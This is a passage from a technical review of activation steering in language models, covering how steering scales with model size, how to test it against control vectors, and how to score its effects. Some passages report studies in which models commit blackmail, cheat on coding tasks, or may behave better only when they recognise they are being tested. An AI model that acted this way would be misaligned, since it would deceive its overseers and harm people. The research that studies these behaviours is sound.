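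Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, found a more regular increase with model size when they steered models towards calling a different tool, such as a calendar instead of a weather service. They used a coefficient of 0.7 at the last layer in every model. In Gemma 3, the share of calls that switched to the chosen tool was 31% at 1B, 56% at 4B, 73% at 12B and 78% at 27B. In Qwen3, it rose from 45% at 0.6B to 78% at 14B.

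Both series end at 78% because the experiment allowed little more. Four of the 15 tool names begin with "get", and an edit at the last layer can change only the first token the model writes, so at most 165 of the 210 switches (79%) were possible. The three strongest models made 161 to 163 of them. The results therefore can't show whether steerability keeps rising among the larger models. With real airline tools, the four Gemma models switched 60%, 57%, 70% and 47% of calls, but each figure comes from only 30 trials.

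Whether a larger model appears easier to steer can depend on the measure used. *Look Before You Steer* calls Gemma 2 9B "dramatically more steerable" than the 2B model because only 2 of 75 features failed to reach a set effect, compared with 12 of 100 in the 2B model. But the features that did reach it needed a higher average coefficient in the 9B model (4.25) than in the 2B model (3.39). The paper also steered both models at layer 20, which is proportionally much deeper in the 2B model.

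### A narrower range of usable strengths

Larger models could also be harder to steer if they break down before the behaviour changes. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tests this on a small scale in Gemma 3. Its author asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon), used the difference between "owl" and "hawk" to steer the model towards "owl", and gave it five simple coding problems at each steering strength. The usable range starts at the strength where the model answers "owl" and ends where it fails at coding. This range narrowed as the models grew, and the largest ones became incoherent before they answered "owl".

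The ratio of the coefficient at which a model breaks down to the one at which its answer changes is better for comparing model sizes than a fixed coefficient. If a larger model only needs bigger coefficients, both should grow by the same factor, leaving the ratio unchanged. For example, if a small model changes its answer at 2 and breaks down at 6, and a large one does so at 6 and 18, the range is three times as wide for the large model, but the ratio is 3 for both. A ratio below 1 means the model breaks down before its answer changes, which a difference in units can't explain.

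The evidence is still thin. The main sweep used one question and a vector from one pair of words, and each coding problem is worth 20 percentage points. The author tried two more factual questions on only the three smaller models and got the same ordering. The author suspects that forcing a model to state a false fact is unusually hard, perhaps because larger models recall facts in more redundant ways. A commenter who tested a different steering method on Gemma 3 models from 270M to 12B reported no clear limit as size increased.

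Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, ran a larger test on OLMo 2, with four unwanted behaviours, four ways of computing the vector and ten coefficients. They combined steering success, coherence and variety of wording into one score. The correlation between size and this score was negative in 14 of 16 combinations of behaviour and method. Since they tested only two sizes, 7B and 32B, this means only that the smaller model had the higher average in those 14. The difference was statistically significant in ten of the 16 combinations, with the 7B model scoring higher in eight and the 32B model in two.

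The comparison also averages over the same ten coefficients for both models instead of using each model's best coefficient. Deshpande and colleagues steered every layer, so the 32B model received the edit 64 times per token and the 7B model only 32 times. The larger model may therefore have been over-steered at more of the ten coefficients. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two models.

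### How calibration changes the trend

Wu, Zhao and Chen tested whether measurement choices can create a trend with model size. They steered 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. They looked for a trend only in the Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B, to avoid mixing families.

The first procedure was deliberately naive. It added the raw difference vector at a fixed layer, using the same coefficient for every model, and scored the result by the probability of the target's first token. The effect rose with every increase in model size, the kind of pattern that papers report as an emergent ability. But as noted earlier, the same coefficient gave relative strengths from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clear relation to size.

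They then made three corrections. They used the same scale of relative strengths in every model. They replaced the first-token probability with the contrast

log P(target words) − log P(control words)

so that a vector for Paris gets no credit for making Tokyo equally likely. And they chose the layer and strength on some concepts and scored the others. The table shows what share of concepts passed their tests for a specific effect, first at a hand-picked setting and then at the selected one, followed by the average change in the contrast at the selected setting.

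| Qwen3 model | Passed, hand-picked setting | Passed, selected setting | Effect, selected setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

With the hand-picked setting, the steering effect could appear to collapse at larger model sizes, whereas the naive procedure showed it rising in the same family. With the selected settings, the effect increased by 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73).

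Since the interval includes zero, Wu, Zhao and Chen detected no trend, but their result doesn't rule one out. Model size doubles about 4.5 times from 0.6B to 14B, so a slope of 0.73 per doubling would add 3.3 to the effect, more than a quarter of the average effect of 12. They estimate that ruling out a slope as small as 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

The interval also leaves out how the slope might change if Qwen's developers trained the models again, because Wu, Zhao and Chen resampled the concepts but kept the same five models. The 1.7B model's effect is two and a half times the 4B model's, which suggests that differences between individual models matter a great deal. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, +0.30, but a 95% interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. Adding Wu, Zhao and Chen's result for Qwen3 32B, 4.9,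 turns the slope negative, to about −0.7. They searched fewer settings for that model, so its best effect may be higher, but a conclusion about size shouldn't depend on one model.

Wu, Zhao and Chen also say that correcting any one of the units, the score or the operating point removes the apparent rise. Their breakdown supports this only for the score, because all four combinations in it use the corrected score, so it never tests correcting the units or the operating point alone. With the score corrected but raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. Correcting all three gave a slightly larger slope, so the corrections removed the evidence for a rise but didn't show that the true slope is smaller.

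Their best-supported result about large models is that steering still works. In all five models with at least 24 billion parameters, the effect was clearly above zero, ranging from 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B to 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B. *Steering the Language Axis* also achieved complete control of the output language in models from four families, across roughly a tenfold range of sizes, after a search for each model. Because control was complete in all of these models, this result can't show whether the larger ones were easier or harder to steer.

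### Testing the proposed causes

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after the edit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar effect, in which later layers partly cancel what earlier ones wrote. If an early component adds x to a word's score and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, only 0.3x is left. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews further evidence that later parts of a model compensate for earlier changes. But most of this research removes components instead of adding vectors, and neither paper shows that the cancellation grows with model size.

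The Llama 2 results fit poorly with the explanation that each additional layer weakens the vector. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model. The 7B, 13B and 70B models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so about 19, 24 and 48 layers followed the edit. The five extra layers from 7B to 13B coincided with a fall of 0.117, and the 24 extra layers from 13B to 70B with a fall of only 0.010. If the explanation were right, the second fall should have been the larger one. A better test would steer several model sizes at equal relative strength and measure how much of the added vector remains after each layer.

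Post-training is another possible explanation for a size trend. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three model sizes, and they suggest that chat training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. If larger models start nearer the maximum, steering could increase the behaviour less in them. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.90 to only 0.96. Reporting the unsteered probability and the change in log-odds would show whether this is happening.

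The obvious experiment is to steer the base and chat versions of every model size. The Pythia and Qwen3 comparisons both used base models and found no clear decline, which is consistent with post-training playing a role. But they tested steering towards particular words rather than refusal, so the target behaviour might explain the difference just as well.

Some large models also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models.

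McKenzie and colleagues controlled for dose unusually well by choosing, for every feature, the steering strength at which the model's first attempt scored an average of 30 out of 100. The models therefore started from similarly bad answers. Even so, Gemma 2 27B explicitly recovered less than 1% of the time, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. Explicit recovery is also too rare to explain a large loss of steering. It can't explain any of the decline in Llama 2, because a multiple-choice test records the answer before the model can correct itself. It could matter more in long answers, especially under certain prompts. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off-topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%.

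The quality of the steering vector can also change with model size. *Self-Improving Model Steering* (2025) builds its steering signal from the model's own outputs and finds that steering improves from 1B to 8B parameters. It attributes the weaker results in small models to short, repetitive outputs that give the method little to learn from. The improvement may therefore come from better vectors rather than a stronger response to a given vector. A related problem arises when the steering features come from a tool trained separately for each model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that steering with such features raised a rhyme's probability nearly 50-fold in Qwen3 0.6B but only about 16-fold in Qwen3 1.7B, and it warns that the tool may have been better trained for one model than for the other.

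Of these explanations, a mismatched dose has the most direct support, because Hao and colleagues saw the peak move to a higher coefficient without getting lower. That explanation doesn't account for the Gemma 3 models that broke down before changing their answer, so a real loss of steerability remains possible for some behaviours.

### A design that isolates size

A convincing test needs a single model family. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found steering vectors with norms above 10,000 in Gemma 3 and below 25 in Llama 3.2, even though the activations had similar numbers of entries. The training method, training data and post-training should also be the same at every size. Google trained Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model's predictions but trained the 27B model in the ordinary way, so a difference in steering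 between them could come from the training method instead of size. Pythia comes close to meeting these requirements for base models, but its models are small and old.

At each model size, the experimenter should extract and check a new vector from the same contrastive pairs, then search the same relative depths and strengths. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should choose the settings on separate data and compare the largest effect each model reaches within the same limit on lost ability. Reporting the effect at every strength tested would also show whether a larger model has a lower peak effect or only needs stronger steering to reach the same peak.

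The number of models matters more than the number of questions. If models vary as much as the five Qwen3 ones did, the standard error of the slope is about 1.25 per doubling, and reducing it to 0.4 would take roughly ten times as many models over the same range of sizes. Several training runs at each size would help most, because they would show how much models of the same size differ. Without them, a replicator who finds a weaker effect in one larger model can report that the recipe worked less well there but can't attribute the difference to size.

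## Checking that the effect comes from the chosen direction

If adding an honesty vector makes a new model more honest, the cause could be the vector's direction, something common to all vectors built the same way, or the disturbance from adding any large vector. Experimenters separate these explanations by repeating the test with control directions, which shouldn't make the model more honest.

### Random vectors of equal length

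The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, added at the same layer and token positions. It tests whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. In a residual stream with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and the steering vector typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096, so the two are almost perpendicular.

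*Steering the Language Axis* reports a vector that clearly passes this check. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, steering from English towards Chinese brought the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, while a random vector of equal length brought it to 2.7%. Steering from Chinese towards English cut the share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector cut it only to 86.6%. Raj's controls also stayed near zero, compared with a mean gain of 0.124 for the real vectors.

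One random vector isn't enough, though. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered OLMo 3.1 32B towards stories with more social events and used a single random vector, perpendicular to theirs, as the control. Such a comparison can show that the steering vector beats that particular vector, but not how much random vectors differ from one another. If an experimenter draws B control vectors and k of them do at least as well as the steering vector, the p-value is

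p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With one control vector, the p-value can't be lower than 0.5. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 control vectors, and more if the experimenter corrects for testing several kinds of control.

Vectors of equal length don't necessarily affect a model equally strongly either. In the blog post *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a vector for calm as opposed to desperation cut a model's blackmail rate from 67% to 13%. Doubling the vector's length eliminated blackmail and left most answers coherent, but random vectors of that doubled length made the output completely incoherent. Incoherent output contains no blackmail, so the blackmail rate alone would probably have made the random vectors look just as effective. A random vector of equal length can also have almost no effect on the model.

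### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

A fairer comparison gives each vector the coefficient at which it disturbs unrelated outputs equally. The standard measure of that disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(x) is the probability that the unsteered model gives to token x, and q(x) is the steered model's probability, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when steering changes nothing. If a model is evenly split between two words and steering shifts the split to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.10.

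In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a set of controls around this measure. They tested a contrastive activation addition vector for reducing sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3 14B. For this vector and every control, they searched for a coefficient that gave an average divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens. They chose the coefficients without looking at the effect on sycophancy, so the search couldn't favour the steering vector.

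For small pushes, the divergence is roughly

KL ≈ ½ c² s

where c is the coefficient and s is the sensitivity of the model's output to that direction, for vectors of length 1. Suppose the output is four times as sensitive to the steering vector as to a random one. At equal length, the steering vector disturbs unrelated text four times as much, and the random vector has to be twice as long to make the test fair. The match holds only for the neutral prompts and text length used to set it, so a replication should keep both.

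Luo and colleagues drew 320 vectors of each of three kinds: fully random vectors, random vectors confined to the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most, and vectors made from the original contrastive pairs with shuffled labels. They scored each vector on 128 questions by how much it widened the gap between the model's scores for the intended answer and the sycophantic one. The steering vector widened the gap by 4.23.

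| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Vectors that matched or beat the steering vector | Corrected p-value | Vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random, within the main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The steering vector had a clearly larger effect than the random vectors, but theirs still averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of the steering vector's. If the model's response were linear in the added vector, the random vectors' effects would average zero, because each direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite. The positive average suggests that disturbing this model in any direction tends to make it less sycophantic on these questions. An experimenter who compared the steered model only with the unsteered one would have attributed this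 general effect to the sycophancy vector.

Luo and colleagues also required the steering vector to beat the controls on the questions where it did worst, and it failed this test against all three kinds of control. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5, so steering had the opposite of the intended effect on at least seven questions. The researchers don't know how sensitive this second test is, so they take the failure to mean only that the vector's specificity is unproven.

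### The reversed vector

Subtracting the steering vector instead of adding it takes one extra run and shows whether the effect depends on the vector's sign. If v and −v both raise a behaviour, the steering is probably disturbing the model rather than acting through the chosen direction. Raj's free-form result fails this check because hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted the vector.

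When the two effects differ in size, it helps to split them. If Δ(v) is the change from adding the vector and Δ(−v) the change from subtracting it, then

signed part = (Δ(v) − Δ(−v)) / 2
common part = (Δ(v) + Δ(−v)) / 2

In *SteerCheck*, the reversed sycophancy vector changed the score by −3.90. The part of the effect that flips with the vector's sign is therefore 4.07, and the part common to both directions is only 0.17. This is good evidence that the vector does more than disturb the model.

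If steering in opposite directions along an axis has opposite effects, the axis matters, but its label may still be wrong. In *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, a blog post on Gemma 2 2B, steering towards "calm and confident" raised the rate of cheating on a coding task from 26% to 44%, and steering the other way cut it to 4%. In the blackmail experiment, steering towards calm reduced misbehaviour. Both vectors had opposite effects when reversed, but the word "calm" wasn't enough to predict which direction would increase misbehaviour. The two posts contrasted calm with different things, which may fully explain the difference.

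A vector that makes a model correct mistaken users might actually make it contradict everyone. To test for this, Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user gets the fact wrong and one in which the user gets it right. They then steered Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model in two ways, which gave four comparisons. In all four, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. The exception was Qwen on one of the two scores.

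The models' results reversed when three people rated free-form answers about the same facts. DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to mistaken users and didn't get clearly worse with other users, while Qwen hardly changed. So even this check has to use the same kind of output as the claim it tests.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling tests whether the labels on the contrastive pairs matter. The experimenter keeps the pairs but swaps the positive and negative example in each with probability one half, then recomputes the vector. The new vector comes from the same texts, chat template and token position, but the labels are random. Luo and colleagues originally expected this to be the strictest of their three controls.

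A shuffled vector can still point almost the same way as the real one. In the earlier two-number example, the differences were (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, 0), with an average of (2, 0). Swapping the first pair turns its difference into (−2, 1), and the new average is (0.67, 0.67), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the original vector. The other ways of swapping give cosines of 1, 0.71, −0.71 or −1. Once the experimenter rescales these vectors, each roughly matches either the steering vector or its reverse, and none is close to perpendicular.

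With real data the overlap is smaller but still large. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. This is close to the agreement measure c from the section on extraction. The better the pairs agree, which is normally a good sign, the more the shuffled vectors resemble the real one. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the part of the shuffled vector that lies along u and its total length shrink at the same rate.

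For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random vectors. Across 21 combinations of layer and dataset in Qwen3 14B and Qwen2.5 7B, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Nobody has yet checked other model families, but an experimenter can do the calculation for any new model from its stored activations, without running the model again.

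In the last row of the table, the four shuffled vectors that beat the steering vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. They are nearly copies of it, so their better results are weak evidence against it. The p-value of 0.016 missed a strict threshold of 0.01 but would have passed the usual 0.05. Luo and colleagues stress that overlap doesn't make the test invalid, provided that swapping the members of a pair would make no difference if the labels were meaningless. But because of the overlap, failing the test can't show that unrelated directions work equally well.

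Leaving the shuffled vector at its natural length causes the opposite problem. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the difference for a typical pair was about twice as long as v. With 100 such pairs, a shuffled vector would be only about a fifth as long as v, so it would have little effect whatever its direction. A replicator who reports that "shuffled labels had no effect" should therefore say whether the vectors had equal length.

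Swapping exactly half of the pairs partly fixes the problem, because whatever all the pairs have in common then cancels. Luo and colleagues did this in later tests, swapping eight pairs in every block of 16, but they didn't measure how much overlap was left.

### Vectors from unrelated contrasts

None of these controls rules out an effect of the method used to build the vector. Any vector built from a coherent contrast might, for example, make a model more decisive or less attentive to its instructions. To test for this, the experimenter builds a vector in the same way from pairs that differ in something irrelevant, and adds it at the same strength as the real one. Of all the control vectors, this one is the most similar to the real vector.

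In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used a control of this kind with function vectors and got opposite results in two models. They gave each model ten worked examples with shuffled answers and added a vector meant to restore the task, which was English-to-Spanish translation in Llama and changing present-tense verbs to past tense in Qwen. They measured how much the vector shifted the output towards the right answer relative to an alternative, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

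| Vector added, all of equal length | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Three structured comparison vectors | −0.316 to 0.085 | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random vector | within the same range | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked. In Qwen, all three structured comparison vectors worked better than the intended one, while the random vector had a much smaller effect. If the random vector had been the only control, Qwen would have seemed to pass this check.

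The Qwen result needs careful interpretation because two of the three structured vectors are related to the task. One is the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled versions of the same prompt, and another is the average of such differences over other prompts, so either might be expected to help. The third is harder to explain. It is a function vector for a different task and should not outperform the vector for the correct task, but it did, scoring at least 0.612.

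Shih and colleagues conclude that specificity depends on the model. Their experiment shows that specificity can't be assumed, but the models also differed in task, layer and coefficient, and any of these might explain the result. Steering strength is a plausible cause. The vector in Llama was 26 times as long as the typical change between the shuffled and correct prompts, and the one in Qwen was 77 times as long. When Shih and colleagues shortened both vectors to the length of that change, their effects fell to 0.017 and 0.007. A vector 77 times that length may well move the model's activations into a region where many structured directions have much the same effect. Repeating the comparison at several strengths, with the same task in both models, would test this.

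*SteerCheck* makes a somewhat cleaner comparison because it set every vector to the same divergence. Vectors for switching from English to French beat all three kinds of control in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, even on the inputs where they did worst. Vectors for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The layer still differed between models, and none of the three passing results held up under a check that allowed for slightly uneven odds in the shuffling. Even so, the results suggest that specificity depends on both the model and the behaviour, and that a control result for one combination doesn't carry over to another.

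A steering effect can be specific to the chosen direction even if that direction doesn't capture the task. In a further test, Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse with them, and part of it remained tied to the old word. Such a vector could pass every control described so far and still fail on a new model whose prompts use different answer labels.

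### When unrelated vectors work as well as the intended ones

A safety experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026, failed this control. In *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team repeated an Anthropic experiment that used steering to see whether a model behaves differently when it is less aware of being tested. The team used a scenario in which the model has an opportunity to commit blackmail. Vectors from contrasts unrelated to testing changed GLM-5's behaviour as much as the intended vectors did.

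The intended vectors changed the model's behaviour, so the experiment replicated in that sense. But vectors for other concepts changed it too, so the effect can't be attributed to awareness of being tested. More misbehaviour under steering therefore doesn't support the usual inference here, that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test.

In Anthropic's own test, one steering vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while "the other vectors, and random controls, had substantially smaller effects", according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result. Random vectors aren't built from a coherent contrast, and a model can respond little to a random vector but strongly to structured ones, as Qwen did in the experiment by Shih and colleagues. A fair comparison of the models would require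 running the same unrelated contrasts on both.

Controls had little effect in some studies and were disruptive in others, probably in part because the types of control and the behaviours differed. A random vector in *Steering the Language Axis* had little chance of imitating the intended effect, because a disturbed model is unlikely to start writing fluent Chinese. Whether a model sends a blackmail email, however, can depend on one decision in the middle of its reasoning, and many kinds of disturbance could change that decision. A model that is already close to switching will also react to smaller disturbances. Controls should therefore matter most for behaviours that a model shows some of the time and can abandon in several ways.

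Dose also matters, because vectors of equal length can disturb one model more than another. In Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiment, perpendicular vectors moved Qwen's output scores proportionally further than Llama's. Matching the divergence that steering causes on neutral prompts would remove much of this difference. If unrelated vectors still worked as well as the intended ones in GLM-5 after this matching, dose could no longer be the main explanation.

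Another possibility is that the supposedly unrelated vectors share a component with the intended one. For instance, two contrasts about different topics may both compare formal text with casual text. The cosines between the vectors would reveal a large overlap, and the experimenter can subtract the shared part and steer with what remains. A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* did this in a rerun of that post's experiment, removing the component common to two vectors to isolate each one's contribution. If the remainder of the intended vector still works and the remainder of the unrelated one doesn't, the overlap was the problem. If both remainders work, the behaviour responds to too many directions for the experimenter to learn much about any of them from this test.

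A replication therefore needs to rerun the controls on the new model, at the operating point chosen for that model, and compare the steering vector with both the controls and the unsteered model. In *SteerCheck*, subtracting the random vectors' average reduces the sycophancy effect from 4.23 to 3.11. In Qwen's past-tense task, a vector for a different task scored at least 0.612, higher than the intended vector's 0.544, so the intended vector's score can't be counted as a partial replication of Llama's 0.824.

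## Scoring the steered behaviour

A steered model can pass one test of a behaviour and fail another, as Llama 2 did with sycophancy in the original experiments. Most researchers score steering by the probability of an answer letter, the likelihood of a complete written answer, another language model's rating of free text, or human ratings. Each measure's errors differ between models, so the scoring can make an effect seem smaller or larger in a new model.

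### The probability of an answer letter

To score a multiple-choice question, the experimenter runs the prompt and reads the model's raw scores for the two letters, z⁺ for the answer showing the behaviour and z⁻ for the other. The usual score is

p = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

averaged over the questions, with and without steering. This is cheap and needs no judge, but it ignores every token except the two letters. If one model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.002 and 0.001 because it was about to write "I", both get a p of 0.67. Reporting the letters' total probability shows when a model has stopped answering in the expected format.

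A preference for one letter distorts the scores more. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 1, but in this model it also raises the log-odds of A over B by 2. The log-odds of the intended answer then rise by 3 when that answer is A and fall by 1 when it is B. If the test has equal numbers of each, the average is a correct +1, but half the inputs look anti-steerable. If A is the intended answer three-quarters of the time, the average doubles to +2.

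Asking every question in both orders and averaging the two changes gives +1 for each question. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters across each dataset, which keeps a letter preference from biasing the average but not the individual slopes. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) averages its TruthfulQA results over three random assignments of the letters. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages each answer's score over several orders, which cancels a letter preference if the preference adds the same amount to whichever answer has the letter.

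The vector itself may also encode the answer's letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected, with the answers always lettered A, B and C in that order. They froze each vector and changed the lettering. If "expected" moves from C to A, its vector should favour A if it encodes the meaning, but still favour C if it encodes the letter.

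With the original lettering, steering widened the gap between the intended answer and its alternative by 4.63 in average log-likelihood. Under the five other letterings, the gap between the letters originally assigned to those answers still widened by 3.00 to 4.13, while the change in the gap between the answers themselves ranged from −0.97 to +2.18.

The models also differed in a larger test that varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. The effect mostly followed an option's letter (or the symbol that replaced it) in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but mostly followed the option's meaning in Qwen2.5 7B. Equal gains in Llama and Qwen could therefore reflect a push towards a letter in Llama and a changed judgement in Qwen.

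These vectors were applied about three-quarters of the way through each model. When Gao and colleagues matched the vectors' lengths and steered halfway through, the effect depended slightly more on the meaning than on the letter. Much published steering uses middle layers, so it may be less affected by this problem. Averaging vectors extracted under all six letterings reduced the letter effect in all four models.

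### The likelihood of a whole answer

An experimenter can score whole prewritten answers instead of letters, using each answer's total log-probability. Comparing an answer that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't gives a score without a judge. Many evaluators divide the total by the number of tokens to avoid penalising long answers, but this makes scores depend on the tokeniser. An answer with a total log-probability of −24 averages −3 per token if the tokeniser splits it into 8 tokens and −2 if it splits it into 12. Leaving out a normalising step can be worse, as in the DoLa scoring error.

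Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, built a test of this kind to meet four requirements:

- The test should resemble open-ended use.
- It should take account of the probabilities behind the text, not only the text the model happens to produce.
- It should allow comparisons between behaviours.
- It should compare the steered model with an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

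They illustrate the second requirement with a vector for short-sightedness, which they added while Llama 2 7B Chat completed a sentence about whether a farsighted person would take a car now or wait for a better one. The model wrote "latter", meaning the choice to wait, so steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had a combined 0.16, so another random seed could easily have given the opposite result.

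For the main test, Pres and colleagues used 50 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours and had GPT-4 write a matching and an opposing answer to each prompt. They measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the matching answers and lowered that of the opposing ones. To avoid counting the model's existing preferences as effects of steering, they focused on the least likely matching answers and the most likely opposing ones. The table gives results for the hardest quarter and the hardest three-quarters of the answers, with log-likelihoods rescaled as in the paper. A negative number means that steering moved the likelihoods in the wrong direction.

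| Method and target | Matching answers, rise | Opposing answers, fall |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | 0.08, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.06 |
| Contrastive activation addition, less hallucination | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.06 |
| Contrastive activation addition, more hallucination | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.01 |
| Contrastive activation addition, corrigibility | −0.01, −0.01 | 0.04, 0.003 |
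| Contrastive activation addition, short-sightedness | −0.02, −0.03 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Inference-time intervention worked in both columns. The short-sightedness vector made both matching and opposing answers less likely, but it reduced the opposing ones more, so the model's preference still shifted as intended. Someone who looked only at the matching answers would conclude that the vector had failed.

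Pres and colleagues conclude that some interventions are less effective than earlier papers reported. Their numbers support this only loosely, because the earlier papers used different scales. They tried one coefficient for contrastive activation addition, reported no confidence intervals, and had only about a dozen answers of each kind in the hardest quarter. Llama may also rarely write answers like GPT-4's. Their near-zero result for a sycophancy vector comes from true and false statements, so it is weak evidence of whether the vector changes sycophancy.

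### Do multiple-choice effects carry over to free text?

When the steered model answers in free text, a judge model reads the question and answer and scores the answer according to written instructions. Free-text evaluation comes closest to how people use a model, and its results often disagree with multiple-choice scores.

Pres and colleagues give an example using a corrigibility vector on Llama 2 7B Chat, with one sampled answer in each format. When the options were listed, the model agreed to speak more formally. When they weren't, it wrote that it couldn't change its tone without authorisation.

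Gao and colleagues provide better evidence using the published contrastive activation addition vectors. The multiple-choice column shows the change in log-likelihood margin at a coefficient of 1. The free-text column shows the change on a 0–10 scale at a coefficient of 2, using the median of three judges. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Behaviour, Llama 2 model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
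| Hallucination, 7B | 2.82 [2.26, 3.38] | 0.29 [−0.65, 1.24] |
| Hallucination, 13B | 3.81 [2.86, 4.84] | 2.72 [1.66, 3.82] |
| Refusal, 7B | 2.80 [2.03, 3.56] | −0.36 [−0.96, 0.04] |
| Refusal, 13B | 3.76 [2.90, 4.70] | 0.10 [−0.16, 0.44] |
| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 [−1.17, 0.58] | 1.74 [1.00, 2.55] |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 [−1.25, −0.08] | 0.49 [−0.04, 1.13] |

Only hallucination in the 13B model clearly rose on both measures. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a blog post that reviews the field, argues that the usual metrics overestimate steering. The refusal results fit this claim, but for sycophancy the multiple-choice test did not detect an effect that appeared in free text.

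Raj found a similar split on Llama 2 7B and three newer models, using a judge that rated answers from 0 to 4. The average sycophancy score was 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. For refusal, the scores were 2.25, 2.62 and 2.51, so steering reduced refusal but did not increase it. Raj chose the settings using multiple-choice questions, and a search on free text might have found better ones.

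Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, show that steering effects can also fail to carry over from one kind of free text to another. They extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, chose the settings on short questions such as how to improve one's public speaking, then applied the vectors to emails and summaries. Many effects weakened, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and header-based structure transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style became stronger.

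Part of this gap may come from the scoring. GPT-4.1 mini rated the short answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o rated the emails and summaries from −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on the judge as well as the task. Using one judge and one scale for both kinds of text would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the task.

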